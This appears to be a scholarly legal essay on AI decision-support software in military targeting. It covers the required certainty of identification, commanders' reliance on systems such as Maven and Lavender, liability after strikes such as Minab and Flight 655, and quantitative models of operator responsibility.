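Some military lawyers dislike how vague the American revision is. *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status*, written by a practitioner for Articles of War, objects that lawyers must now tell commanders to presume civilian status without being able to say how much certainty overcomes the presumption. *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War* (Voss, 2023) also finds that the changes create confusion about how to implement them.

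A fixed numerical threshold for certainty would be too low for a planned strike on a rocket depot or too high for responding to a missile approaching a ship. Schmitt and Schauss also think nobody can express the value of an attack mathematically or calculate its chance of success precisely. Dorsey's objection to turning legal judgements into numbers applies here too.

These are good objections to using one number for every attack, but software still needs a numerical cut-off rather than a standard such as "reasonable". The sensible approach is to use the cut-off to decide what people examine, not to treat a score above it as proof that the target is lawful.

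### What the law allows for soldiers' safety

Soldiers' safety can affect the required certainty, the precautions that are feasible, and the military advantage that attackers weigh against harm to bystanders.

The United Kingdom addressed how much certainty is required when it ratified the Protocol in 1998. Its manual on armed conflict reserves the benefit of the doubt for cases of "substantial doubt", and adds that the rule of doubt does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops under his command or to preserve the military situation. France made a similar statement. Schmitt and Schauss treat danger to troops as one factor in whether a doubt is substantial. That seems a better reading than one that always puts troops' safety first, because protection in cases of substantial doubt would serve no purpose if any danger to troops cancelled it.

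Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) cites a treaty that defines feasible precautions as those practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances, "including humanitarian and military considerations". Schmitt counts protecting the attacker's forces among these considerations. A commander may therefore decline to send a patrol across a minefield to look through a window. But if a drone could look through the same window at no risk to anyone, her soldiers' safety is no reason to skip the check.

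Whether soldiers' safety also counts as military advantage is less settled. Australia declared on ratifying the Protocol that it does. The case for counting it is easiest to make when the target threatens the soldiers, because destroying a mortar that is shelling them is plainly an advantage. The case is harder to make when the danger comes from the attackers' choice of tactics. A commander might bomb a building because storming it would be dangerous, and then count the soldiers' safety as an advantage of the bombing. The commander would then be using their safety both to rule out a method safer for civilians and to justify the civilian deaths from the bombing.

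None of these rules specifies how much weight a soldier's life should get relative to a civilian's, so they do not settle the moral dispute about how much risk soldiers should accept. That dispute matters less for planned strikes, since another day of checking seldom puts a soldier in danger.

### When may a commander rely on the software?

Lawyers usually judge a decision by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. The law permits reliance on automated aids, as Blanchard and Bruun observe, but it limits that reliance.

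Suppose the captain's system marks a vehicle as a launcher. She knows that in tests on similar vehicles in similar terrain, 95 of every 100 vehicles it marked were launchers. The live video is consistent with a launcher, the street is empty, and the vehicle is about to leave. Approving the strike within a minute looks reasonable, even if the vehicle turns out to be a lorry. Approving a strike on a man just as quickly wouldn't look reasonable if she had only his name and a score, and he would be at the same address tomorrow.

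The Air Force tool that reported 90 percent confidence and was right about 25 percent of the time is a harder case. An officer who had only the display might reasonably believe it, but a superior who had seen the test results could not. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, stress that legality can depend on what a commander should have known, not only on what she knew. Article 57 covers people who plan attacks as well as those who approve them, so a headquarters can't meet its duty by withholding the test results from the officer.

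Whoever verifies a recommendation has to find out what the score doesn't establish, including whether the information is current, whether the person fits a legal category and not just a pattern, and who else is nearby. *Deciding with AI Systems* (Anna Greipl, Articles of War, 2025) gives the example of software that looks for threats in how people walk. If its training data contained few disabled people, it might flag a man because of his limp. An officer who watched the same video and found his gait suspicious would only be repeating the software's mistake.

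Officers reportedly spent twenty seconds checking each target on Lavender's lists, to confirm that the target was male. That is hard to reconcile with doing everything feasible, unless they had no way to learn more.

Commanders may reply that they had no time. Human Rights Watch argues that a party can't use an AI system to shorten its own timetable and then cite the lack of time as an excuse for not taking precautions. This argument is mostly persuasive, but speed can have real military value, and the definition of "feasible" includes military considerations. The reason for haste should therefore apply to the particular target. The risk that a target will move, for example, can't justify haste in attacking a building.

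Woodcock and Dorsey warn that fast, automated targeting could gradually become normal, and that people would then judge what is reasonable by that norm. An armed force's own rules offer some protection against this. According to a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst whom they cite, internal rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years. Using much older information isn't automatically unlawful, since armed forces often set stricter rules than the law does, but the rule is evidence of what the force considered practicable.

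### Could it be unlawful to ignore the software?

If the people planning an attack have a reliable system that can check in seconds whether civilians are present, "everything feasible" plausibly includes using it. A commander who switched it off to save time would need a good reason. The argument is stronger if the system has already given a warning. If it marks a farmer walking across a field and the officer fires without looking, she may breach both the duty to verify and the duty to call off an attack that has turned out to be wrong.

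She still doesn't have to obey the system, since she may have better information or know that it mistakes scarecrows for people. But she must check its warnings even if most of them are wrong, as long as the checks are quick enough to be feasible.

Ignoring a reliable warning that a building is a school can violate the duty of precaution, but ignoring a reliable recommendation to attack a launcher generally can't, because the law doesn't require the attack. Armed forces that want to reduce legal risk therefore have more reason to invest in software that finds civilians than in software that finds targets, although target-finding software gets most of the publicity.

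### Does decision support weaken the precautions?

*AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) argues chiefly that armed forces often wrongly present decision-support systems as harmless aids. It uses reports from Gaza to argue that the systems now take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and so may limit or even exclude people's involvement in decisions with legal consequences. System errors, people's biases and speed make each other worse. An error is more dangerous if officers tend to believe it, and more dangerous still if they have no time to check it.

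The strongest reply is that officers without such software make mistakes too. In an earlier debate about autonomous weapons, Heller (2023) argued that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who sees accurately and reasons calmly, whereas real soldiers have biases too. A supporter of decision support can add that staff who assemble intelligence faster have more time to verify it. The fair comparison is therefore between officers with the software and the same officers without it.

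Woodcock and Dorsey answer that even this comparison is too simple if it treats software and people as competitors, since they produce the result together. The software also changes how many attacks a staff can prepare. Suppose a staff without it approves 60 targets a day, and 5 percent are wrong. With it, the staff approves 300 a day, and 3 percent are wrong. The error rate falls, but the number of wrong targets rises from 3 to 9 a day. A supporter could reply that the number of correct targets also rises, from 57 to 291 a day, which may shorten the war.

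The rules on targeting apply to each attack separately, so they do not directly settle whether this is an improvement. All 300 decisions might be reasonable even if the daily number of mistaken strikes triples. Dorsey and Bo's argument is strongest where the speed also makes individual checks worse, as the reports about Lavender suggest. It is weaker where a force uses the saved time for verification, but armed forces publish almost nothing showing how often they do this.

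### Reviews, Directive 3000.09 and the United Nations

Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. It is less clear whether this covers software that only recommends attacks. A system that ranks people for attack has much more influence over who dies than a paper map, which nobody would expect to undergo legal review. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to require legal reviews of decision-support systems and to treat the systems as a means or method of warfare.

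A useful review would have to examine both the code and how a force intends to use the system. The same list of names could be lawful as the start of a week's investigation and unlawful as a queue for 20-second approvals. Human Rights Watch points out that tests reveal only part of how such systems behave and that data from one war may not suit another. A review can also go out of date. Central Command's dozens of changes to Maven after Minab could have introduced new errors along with the improvements, and a review of the old version would not have found them.

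Directive 3000.09 leaves out decision support, so there is no internal procedure designed for targeting software, but the law of war still applies to it. Besides legal reviews, Rosen and Anderson-Samways would have the directive require that one named person be accountable for each engagement, that an operator review every AI-generated target at each stage, and that records be kept of how the system reached its output. Reviewing every target would take operators a lot of time in a campaign with 1,000 targets a day, and that burden may be part of the requirement's purpose. The June 2026 memorandum allowed 90 days for updating the directive, which ran out by the end of September.

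International talks have also paid less attention to decision support than to autonomous weapons. States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade, mainly in a group of experts under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and broadly agree that existing law applies to them. Blanchard and Bruun describe three options for states: add decision support to those talks, start a separate process, or do neither. Adding it would save diplomatic effort but could slow negotiations that are already difficult.

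In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/58, which led to informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026. States and other participants discussed how existing law applies and where it might need additions, but the exchanges could not produce binding rules. In its briefing for the exchanges, Human Rights Watch called for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until safeguards are in place. Such a moratorium would stop officers from approving a person as a target because of a system's score. States would need to word it so that they could still use software to discover that a target on an old list had become a school.

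## Who is legally liable when a recommended engagement is wrong?

A strike can violate the law of war without anyone committing a crime. The state is responsible for the violation, but a criminal court must find a particular person guilty and usually needs proof of what that person knew. When software recommends the wrong target, the people who approved the attack may all have believed the recommendation was correct.

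### The approving officer and the operator

Article 8 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian objects. Article 30 requires intent and knowledge unless the Statute provides otherwise. People have knowledge if they are aware that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will follow in the ordinary course of events. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact is a defence only if it means that the accused lacked the required intent or knowledge.

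Suppose a captain approves a strike on a lorry because the system marks it as a rocket launcher. She meant to destroy the vehicle but didn't know it was a civilian object, so on the usual reading of the Rome Statute she is not guilty. Article 32 does not require her belief to be reasonable. Even an absurd belief is a defence if it was sincere, although judges are less likely to accept that she held it.

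The recommendation helps her defence in two ways. It caused the mistake, and a recording of the screen, with its label and confidence level, is good evidence that she was sincere. Her defence is also stronger if she looked less closely. If she had watched the video, she might have seen the load of timber, and then she could not claim to have believed the label. Some legal systems treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. That rule might apply to an officer who avoided the video for fear of what it would show, but not to one who simply trusted the software.

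An operator who only forwards the recommendation is even harder to convict. The Statute covers people who assist a crime for the purpose of facilitating it, and someone who passes on a false label believing it to be true has no such purpose.

### Is it enough to accept a risk?

The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a broader view of the mental element when it tried Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose troops shelled and sniped at civilians during the siege of Sarajevo. In 2003 the trial judges held that "wilfully" attacking civilians includes attacking them recklessly, though not negligently. A reckless attacker isn't certain of hitting civilians but accepts the possibility. In cases of doubt, prosecutors had to show that a reasonable person could not have believed the victim was a combatant. In 2006 the appeals judges agreed that "wilfully" includes recklessness.

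Human Rights Watch's *Iran* likewise treats serious violations as war crimes if people commit them deliberately or recklessly. But the ICC does not have to follow the Galić ruling. The tribunal was interpreting the word "wilfully" from Additional Protocol I, while the Rome Statute uses "intentionally" and adds the general rule in Article 30. The case was also very different from one involving a mistaken recommendation, since Galić's forces were terrorising a city.

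Marta Bo examined the mental element of this crime in a 2021 article on autonomous weapons. The hard case is someone who deploys a weapon knowing that it may hit civilians, but not wanting it to. This person will rarely be guilty if the crime requires knowledge that the victims are civilians, but could be convicted if accepting a serious risk is enough. The choice between these standards also decides whether a court could convict an officer who approved a recommendation she knew to be doubtful.

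Recklessness has to mean accepting a risk that is substantial and unjustified, because everyone who fires without complete certainty accepts some risk. An officer who fires at a parked lorry when the probability that it is a launcher is 0.6, although she could safely watch it for another hour, looks reckless. An officer who fires at the same probability on an object approaching her ship may not.

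When a commander approves a long list of targets, it seems better to ask whether he tolerated errors that he could easily have prevented, which is a question about recklessness, than whether he knew some errors would occur. If 10 percent of the 37,000 people on Lavender's reported list were not militants, a commander who approved attacks on the whole list could be practically certain that some of the dead would be civilians, even if he couldn't name one. A prosecutor might argue that he knew this would happen in the ordinary course of events. But a commander who approves 10,000 strikes, of which 99.9 percent are correct, can be equally sure that some are wrong. If that certainty were enough for guilt, nobody could lawfully command a large campaign.

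### Superiors

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is responsible for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. A civilian superior is responsible only if he knew about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

Article 28 makes a commander responsible for his subordinates' crimes if he knew or should have known about them. "Should have known" is close to negligence, and a general who never asks how his staff manage to approve targets in 20 seconds might meet that standard. But if his subordinates all sincerely believed the recommendations, their mistake may mean that they committed no crime, in which case he would not be liable under Article 28 either.

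He could still be guilty in his own right if, for example, he had seen tests showing that most of the labels were wrong and hid the results from the captain because he didn't care whom she attacked. The Statute covers people who commit a crime through somebody else, even if that person is innocent.

### Dereliction of duty

American military law can punish carelessness directly through Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, which prohibits dereliction of duty. As Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* explains, prosecutors must show that the accused had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. They do not have to show that the accused intended to hit a civilian. The maximum confinement is about two years, even for wilful dereliction that causes a death. The offence applies only to service members, not to civilian analysts or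 software engineers.

Dereliction can also cover a false negative. The Stark's weapons control station was empty while a known threat approached, and leaving it empty could be a breach of duty even though an Iraqi pilot fired the missiles. Under Article 99 of the same code, neglect that endangers a unit in the presence of the enemy is in principle punishable by death. On paper, an American officer can therefore face a heavier penalty for negligently missing an attack than for negligently approving a strike on a lorry driver.

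Negligence is harder to define when the recommendation comes from software. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, argues that no published Australian doctrine yet sets the standard for a commander deciding whether to act on such a recommendation. Its example is a commander who has 90 seconds to decide on a recommendation with a confidence score of 0.94, from an ally's model that she can't fully audit. The article proposes that the operator read out the confidence score, the model's identity and the origin of the data, and that a legal officer ask whether the target can be identified as lawful independently of the AI.

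Such a procedure would give a court a definite requirement to enforce and a record for checking whether it was met. It could also protect an officer from liability for following the procedure without thinking.

The US military often disciplines people administratively instead of putting them on trial. After an American aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz in 2015, the military disciplined 16 people and charged none with a crime. General Joseph Votel, who then headed Central Command, said the strike was not a war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital.

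### Minab: did anyone commit a crime?

A March 2026 Just Security article on the Minab strike found that an attack on a functioning school breaches the rule of distinction on its face, and that failing to check the building's current status would be a separate breach of the duty of precaution. But the article described a war-crimes conviction of any individual as unlikely on the facts then known, because nobody in the targeting chain appeared to have known the building was a school.

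According to the analysis, dereliction of duty is a more promising charge. US doctrine requires current target data and does not let officers simply accept an inherited label, so someone may have neglected a duty. Prosecutors would still have to connect the failure to an individual. That may be difficult, since a military lawyer who relied on the same stale label would have missed the error too.

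The analysis described three missiles hitting the compound, though later accounts mention two, and left open whether anyone reviewed the first impact before the next missile was launched. Nothing published shows that anyone saw children sheltering there and still allowed another launch, but if someone did, the defence of mistake would fail for that missile.

Just Security also thought command responsibility unlikely unless commanders had received specific warnings of the misclassification, but it applied the stricter test, which the Rome Statute reserves for civilian superiors. Two of CNN's sources on the bypassed warnings later said the commanders' decision directly contributed to the strike, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

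Their account considerably strengthens the case for dereliction, because a commander who has seen a prompt to re-verify a record can hardly claim there was no reason to check it. It also makes recklessness plausible. But it does not establish knowledge, because the warnings did not identify a school, and the 2019 note about changes at the site never reached commanders, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026).

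Whether the commanders were reckless depends partly on how much risk the warnings implied. In the earlier invented example, each flagged site had a less than 1 percent chance of having become civilian, which a defence lawyer would call small. A prosecutor would reply that the commanders were approving the whole list and could expect five of its targets to be wrong. The prosecutor has the better argument where the strikes could have been delayed.

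Staff who really believed Maven would catch stale records were not consciously taking the risk, but they may still have been negligent.

### The UN mission's reasoning

In September 2026 the UN fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian objects, according to the passage quoted in Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026). The mission noted that the United States had not answered its requests for information.

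The mission reasoned that the school was clearly identifiable as civilian and that no evidence showed any military use. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which ruled out a stray missile or damage from the attack on the base. The mission therefore considered the failure to update the intelligence and verify the target to be more than negligence. It found that the United States had struck while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", as quoted in The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026) says that the mission treated this recklessness as enough to show that the United States had acted "wilfully". The mission thus took the same broad view of the mental element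 as the judges in Galić.

The Straits Times adds that, according to the mission, the United States relied on unverified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. If so, the old database label was not the only reason for the strike, and investigators would need to ask who supplied the newer intelligence and how thoroughly anyone checked it.

As a basis for criminal charges, the weakest part of the mission's reasoning is that it attributes awareness to the United States as a whole. A court would have to find that a particular person was aware of the risk and still went ahead. It could not combine the knowledge of the analyst who noticed the changes with the decision of a commander who never saw the note. The reported warnings may establish awareness, but only for commanders who saw them.

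The choice of crime is also open to dispute. The Rome Statute does not list indiscriminate attacks as a separate crime, and Additional Protocol I treats one as a grave breach only if the attacker knows that it will cause excessive civilian losses. The mission's version of the crime therefore has to rest on customary law. Critics can add that a precise strike on one building is an odd example of an indiscriminate attack. The mission's defenders could answer that an attack on a building is not directed at a military objective unless someone has properly checked that it is one. Calling the deaths collateral damage would not help the attackers because, as the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* observes, the school was the direct object of a precision strike.

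Opinio Juris gave a clear verdict in its title. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, Rona (2026) thought the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is also a much lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt needed for a conviction.

A trial is unlikely. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the ICC, so the court could try an American over Minab only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council referred the case, and the United States could veto a referral. The State Department has said it gives the mission's findings no credibility. The American inquiry is an Army Regulation 15-6 investigation, which Lawfare describes as a fact-finding inquiry directed by a commander. It can recommend further action, but it is not a prosecution.

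### Why developers rarely pay

Relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the US government and companies that helped build the Vincennes's Aegis system, alleging that the system was defective. In Koohi v. United States (1992), a federal appeals court rejected both sets of claims. Congress allows some negligence suits against the government but excludes claims arising from the military's combatant activities in time of war. The court held that this exclusion covered the Gulf operations even though Congress had not declared war, and that it applied even if the crew had chosen its target foolishly.

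The court protected the manufacturers for a related reason. It held that American forces in authorised combat owe no duty of reasonable care to the people they direct force against, and that suits against suppliers would create such a duty indirectly. This reasoning treats a false positive as part of combat, which is a strange result for airline passengers whom the American crew attacked only because it had misidentified their aircraft.

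Suppliers have a second protection, the government contractor defence. The Supreme Court set it out in Boyle v. United Technologies (1988), after a Marine drowned in a crashed helicopter whose escape hatch opened outwards against the water. A supplier of military equipment is not liable for a design defect under state law if three conditions hold:

- the government approved reasonably precise specifications;
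- the equipment conformed to them;
- the supplier warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

These conditions fit a hatch better than a trained model, because an official can approve a drawing of a hatch, but nobody specifies in advance how a model will score every lorry carrying pipes. A supplier's defence would be stronger if the Pentagon had chosen the cut-off score and accepted the resulting error rates, and weaker if the supplier's own tests had shown that the model mistook lorries for launchers and it had not told the Pentagon.

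The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) cites two people familiar with Maven's contracts, who said the government retains primary responsibility for the quality of the data. They added that users often come to understand a tool differently from what the contract provides. If Palantir knew that officers were relying on Maven to catch stale records when it couldn't, and the Pentagon didn't know, the duty to warn might matter. No public evidence shows that this happened, and even if it had, families from Minab would still face the ruling in Koohi.

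Suppliers have also avoided liability for missed threats. The estate of a sailor killed on the Stark sued companies that supplied the ship's anti-missile defences. In Zuckerbraun v. General Dynamics (1991), another appeals court upheld the dismissal because the evidence about how those defences worked was a state secret.

There is a reasonable argument for protecting suppliers from lawsuits, since the government decides what to buy and how to use it, and would probably pay for their insurance through higher prices. But if nobody can sue, suppliers have less reason to look for errors. The Pentagon could restore some of that incentive by writing limits on tested error rates into its contracts and withholding payment when a system exceeds them.

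### What states owe

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if no individual is guilty. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict that violates the rules must pay compensation where the case demands it. Human Rights Watch describes a wider duty of full reparation, which also includes rehabilitation for the victims. The state is responsible whether the error began with an analyst or a program, because it used both.

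States disagree about whether an honest mistake violates the rule of distinction. According to Just Security, the rule is objective, so an attack on a civilian object violates it whatever the attackers believed, but the United States considers a reasonable, good-faith belief sufficient for compliance. If the captain's belief about the lorry was reasonable, the driver's family would have a claim under the objective view but not under the American one. The dispute matters less for Minab, because a failure to verify is a violation under either view.

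Victims also have few places to bring a claim, because only states can bring cases against each other at the International Court of Justice. Iran sued the United States there in 1989 over Flight 655, and the two settled in 1996, almost eight years after the deaths. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for 248 Iranian victims, $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for each of the others, without admitting legal liability. For Kunduz, the US military offered condolence payments of $6,000 per death, also without accepting that it owed them.

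After a false negative, the obvious state to seek compensation from is the attacker. Iraq agreed in 1989 to pay about $27 million for the 37 sailors who died on the Stark, roughly three times as much per victim as the later settlement for Flight 655. The sailors' families could not sue the US government, because the Supreme Court held in Feres v. United States (1950) that service members cannot claim damages from it for injuries that arise from their service.

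British law is more open to claims against the defence ministry. In Smith v. Ministry of Defence (2013), the UK Supreme Court let families of soldiers killed in Iraq pursue claims about equipment and training. One claim concerned a British tank crew that had fired on another British tank, allegedly because it lacked better identification equipment. The ruling shows how a defence ministry might have to answer in court for buying a poor system, even if no court would second-guess the soldiers who used it in battle.

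### War torts

The law professor Rebecca Crootof wants states to pay compensation in more cases. In a 2016 article she argued that an autonomous weapon might cause a serious violation of the law of war without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly, in which case no one could be guilty of a war crime. She proposed holding states liable for "war torts", a tort being a civil wrong that entitles the victim to compensation. In 2022 she extended the idea to lawful attacks that harm civilians. States would then owe money to the lorry driver's family, even if the captain had done nothing wrong, and to the families of the residents killed beside a real launcher.

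The proposal suits decision support well, because a claimant would not have to prove whether the software, the data or the officer was at fault. Crootof intends it to supplement war-crimes trials.

One objection is that a rich state might treat the payments as a fee for killing. At the rates of the 1996 settlement, the payment for a wage earner would be a fraction of the roughly $2 million price of a Tomahawk missile. Higher payments would deter more, but they would also encourage states to deny strikes and avoid investigating them. A state that uses human shields might also collect compensation for their deaths, unless the rules reduced its claim.

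Payments would also make false positives more expensive without changing the consequences of false negatives, so a force might raise its threshold and miss more real threats. That could be an improvement if the force had been giving too little weight to foreign civilians, but it would be harder to justify for a battery that protects a city's residents.

States would have to agree to the system Crootof proposes, and the ones that carry out the most strikes have the least reason to. Her proposal is therefore more convincing about what victims should receive than about what they will receive.

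| Who | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|
| Operator who forwards the recommendation | War crime only for knowingly assisting one; dereliction (US) for negligence | Dereliction (US) for negligence |
| Officer who approves or refuses | War crime for intent and knowledge, or for recklessness on the Galić reading; dereliction (US) for negligence | Dereliction (US) for negligence; a heavier charge if neglect endangers a unit before the enemy |
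| Superior | Command responsibility if a military superior knew or should have known, but only if subordinates committed a crime; dereliction (US) for the superior's own negligence | Dereliction (US) for the superior's own negligence |
| Developer | Rarely liable in the US, because of Koohi and Boyle; most exposed if it hid a known danger | Rarely liable in the US, because of Boyle and state secrecy |
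| State | Liable for violations without proof of individual guilt, though the US accepts reasonable mistakes; liable without any fault under Crootof's proposal | Usually owes victims nothing; British courts allow some negligence claims by soldiers' families, while US law bars them |

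## How much responsibility do operators have, feel and get blamed for?

Courts decide whether an operator broke a rule. They rarely have to measure how much her choice determined the outcome, and they don't need to ask how responsible she felt. Researchers have tried to measure both, along with how much other people blame her. An officer who approves almost every recommendation may have little influence over who dies, yet feel awful about the deaths for years and take most of the blame in the newspapers.

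### The operator's influence

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to calculate an operator's causal responsibility. Their measure depends on how well an observer could predict her actions from the aid's output. Her share of responsibility ranges from 0, when the output reveals exactly what she will do, to 1, when it reveals nothing about what she will do.

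For the cases in between, they use entropy, which expresses uncertainty as a number. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 95 percent of the time has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, because someone who always guesses heads will seldom be wrong. If p is the probability of each possible outcome, the formula is

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Suppose an aid says "attack" for half of the vehicles it examines and "hold" for the rest, and a captain follows it 95 percent of the time either way. An observer who can't see the aid's output knows only that she attacks half of the vehicles, so the entropy of her action is 1 bit. Once the observer sees the output, the chance that she follows it is 0.95 and the chance that she doesn't is 0.05. The remaining entropy is

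−(0.95 × log₂ 0.95) − (0.05 × log₂ 0.05) = 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29

Her share is the remaining uncertainty divided by the original uncertainty, or 0.29 / 1 = 0.29.

| How often she follows the aid | Her share |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 75% | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0 |

The operator's share of 0.29 is higher than the rate at which she overrules the aid (one in 20 cases, or 0.05) because the observer doesn't know which recommendations she will reject.

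The share measures a captain's influence, but not whether she deserves blame. Two captains could both follow the aid 95 percent of the time and both have a share of 0.29. One studies every video and usually agrees with the aid because she and the aid are both good at recognising launchers. The other never looks at the video, but rejects one recommendation in 20 at random so that her record seems thoughtful.

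The share measures how independent a captain's actions are from the aid, which is only part of what people usually mean by control. A captain who ignored the aid and tossed a coin would have a share of 1. One who always did the opposite of what the aid recommended would have a share of 0, even though she overruled it every time, because its output would perfectly predict her actions.

### Why a better aid leaves the operator less influence

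Douer and Meyer apply their model to a weapon system whose operator has some evidence of her own. For example, she might have a camera picture while the aid analyses electronic signals. A rational operator combines the two. The more accurate the aid is, the more weight she should give it, and the less often her own evidence changes the decision.

In their example, a fifth of the objects are targets, and the operator and the aid weigh the two errors in the same way. Her share of the responsibility drops below 20 percent once the aid is more than twice as sensitive as she is, and is close to zero once it is more than three times as sensitive. If the two are equally sensitive, her share is 40 to 60 percent when both are good and 60 to 80 percent when both are poor, since a poor aid gives her little reason to change her mind.

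An armed force that buys a much better aid should expect its operators to have less influence, unless they have good information that the aid lacks. Douer and Meyer conclude that a policy of keeping a human "in the loop" can be misleading. Such a policy gives someone a duty without ensuring that she has much influence.

Her share of the responsibility rises again if she and the aid's designers weigh the errors very differently. With an aid three times as sensitive as she is, it can rise from under 10 percent to between 40 and 50 percent. If the designers set a low cut-off for alerts because they cared mostly about missed launchers, a captain who is more worried about lorry drivers can't simply accept the aid's alerts.

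The model gives the operator the same share of responsibility whether a weapon waits for her approval or fires unless she stops it. This is awkward for American policy, which treats the first as decision support and the second as an autonomous weapon. But the model leaves out time. If a captain has four seconds to decide and does nothing, the first weapon doesn't fire and the second does.

The model also assumes that the operator knows how accurate the aid is and that her behaviour is stable. Her share of responsibility may be quite different early in a quiet shift than six hours later, when 200 recommendations are waiting.

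### Judging a single decision

The share is an average over many decisions, so an investigator can't use it to judge one strike. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) adds two measures for single events. One is how much the operator's own evidence contributed to the probability on which she should have acted. The other is how reasonable her action was, given that probability.

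The paper's main example is abstract, but it can be applied to the launchers and lorries. A fifth of the vehicles are launchers. The aid labels one vehicle a launcher, and based on the aid's record, the label has a 0.72 probability of being right. The operator's own evidence, taken alone, implies a probability of only 0.01 that the vehicle is a launcher. Combining the two gives 0.08. She holds fire, and the vehicle turns out to be a launcher.

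In the example, a correct decision earns 10 points, a wrong attack loses 10 and a missed launcher loses 20. A wrong attack is 20 points worse than the correct decision, and a miss is 30 points worse. The earlier formula puts the threshold for attacking at 20 / (20 + 30), or 0.4. At a probability of 0.08, holding fire was clearly the better choice. Her evidence contributed 79 percent of the information by their measure, and her own judgement largely determined the result. She rejected correct advice, but her decision was fully reasonable given what she knew.

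The reasonableness score runs from 0 to 1, but it depends on the scale used for the points. In this example, attacking would have scored almost 0. If we divided all the points by 100, attacking would score about 0.85, even though the choice would be the same. Holding fire scores 1 either way, so the score can be used to identify the better option but not to reliably measure how bad the other one was.

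Investigators would also need to know what the operator saw. That may be hard to establish if they depend on her memory, as the Vincennes inquiry did for much of what the ship's crew saw.

### How responsible operators feel

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested their model on 60 students who played factory inspectors. The students judged from the length of a rectangle whether a product was defective, while a red or green light showed an aid's classification. The task was harder for half of the students, and everyone used both a good aid and a poor one.

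| Student's own ability | Aid | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt contribution (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Poor | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Poor | Good | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Good | Poor | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Good | Good | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The students had a fairly accurate sense of their own influence, and those who contributed less to the decisions also felt that they had contributed less. The model was least accurate for students with poor ability and a good aid, who kept almost four times as much influence as they should have. They overestimated themselves, and would have done better by ignoring the rectangle and copying the light.

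Douer and Meyer call the last column subjective responsibility, but they measured it by asking the students how much they had relied on the aid. They also asked a question closer to the ordinary meaning of responsibility, which was whether a human using the aid "remains responsible for the classification process". Students with poor ability and a good aid rated this 4.3 on average, but rated their own contribution only 2.5. The two questions aren't strictly comparable, and Douer and Meyer adjusted the scales before concluding that people judge others much as they judge themselves. Still, the unadjusted answers suggest that people may hold someone responsible for a process that she barely influences.

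In a second experiment, 30 students who were poor at telling defective products from intact ones used two good aids. One gave the two kinds of error the same weight as the students did. The other had such a low cut-off that it marked nearly every defective product but also 65 percent of the intact ones. The students' share of the responsibility was 43 percent with the first aid and 85 percent with the second, and they felt more responsible with the second. Despite their greater influence, they then told good products from bad ones only about as well as they would have without any aid, partly because they distrusted its green light, which was right 99 percent of the time. Officers given an aid that raises many false alarms may likewise have more influence and feel more responsible while making worse decisions.

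*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) used a task closer to killing someone than rejecting a faulty product is. In it, 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels played drone pilots who had 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack a group of enemies, sometimes with advice from an AI. In the hard cases, an attack would endanger civilians or infrastructure, while holding fire could endanger allied troops. After each decision, participants saw the outcome and then rated their responsibility from −100 to 100.

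Participants' ratings of how responsible they felt averaged 75.2 without the AI and 69.1 with it. Time pressure also lowered the ratings, from 73.3 to 70.8. Both differences were statistically significant but small, and participants still felt largely responsible under every condition.

Salatino and colleagues think time pressure may have lowered responsibility ratings by making people rely too much on the AI. But the drop is an average that includes decisions made without AI, and a simpler explanation is that people feel less responsible for a choice they had to rush. The researchers don't report how often participants followed the AI's advice, so we can't tell whether people felt less responsible because they really had less influence.

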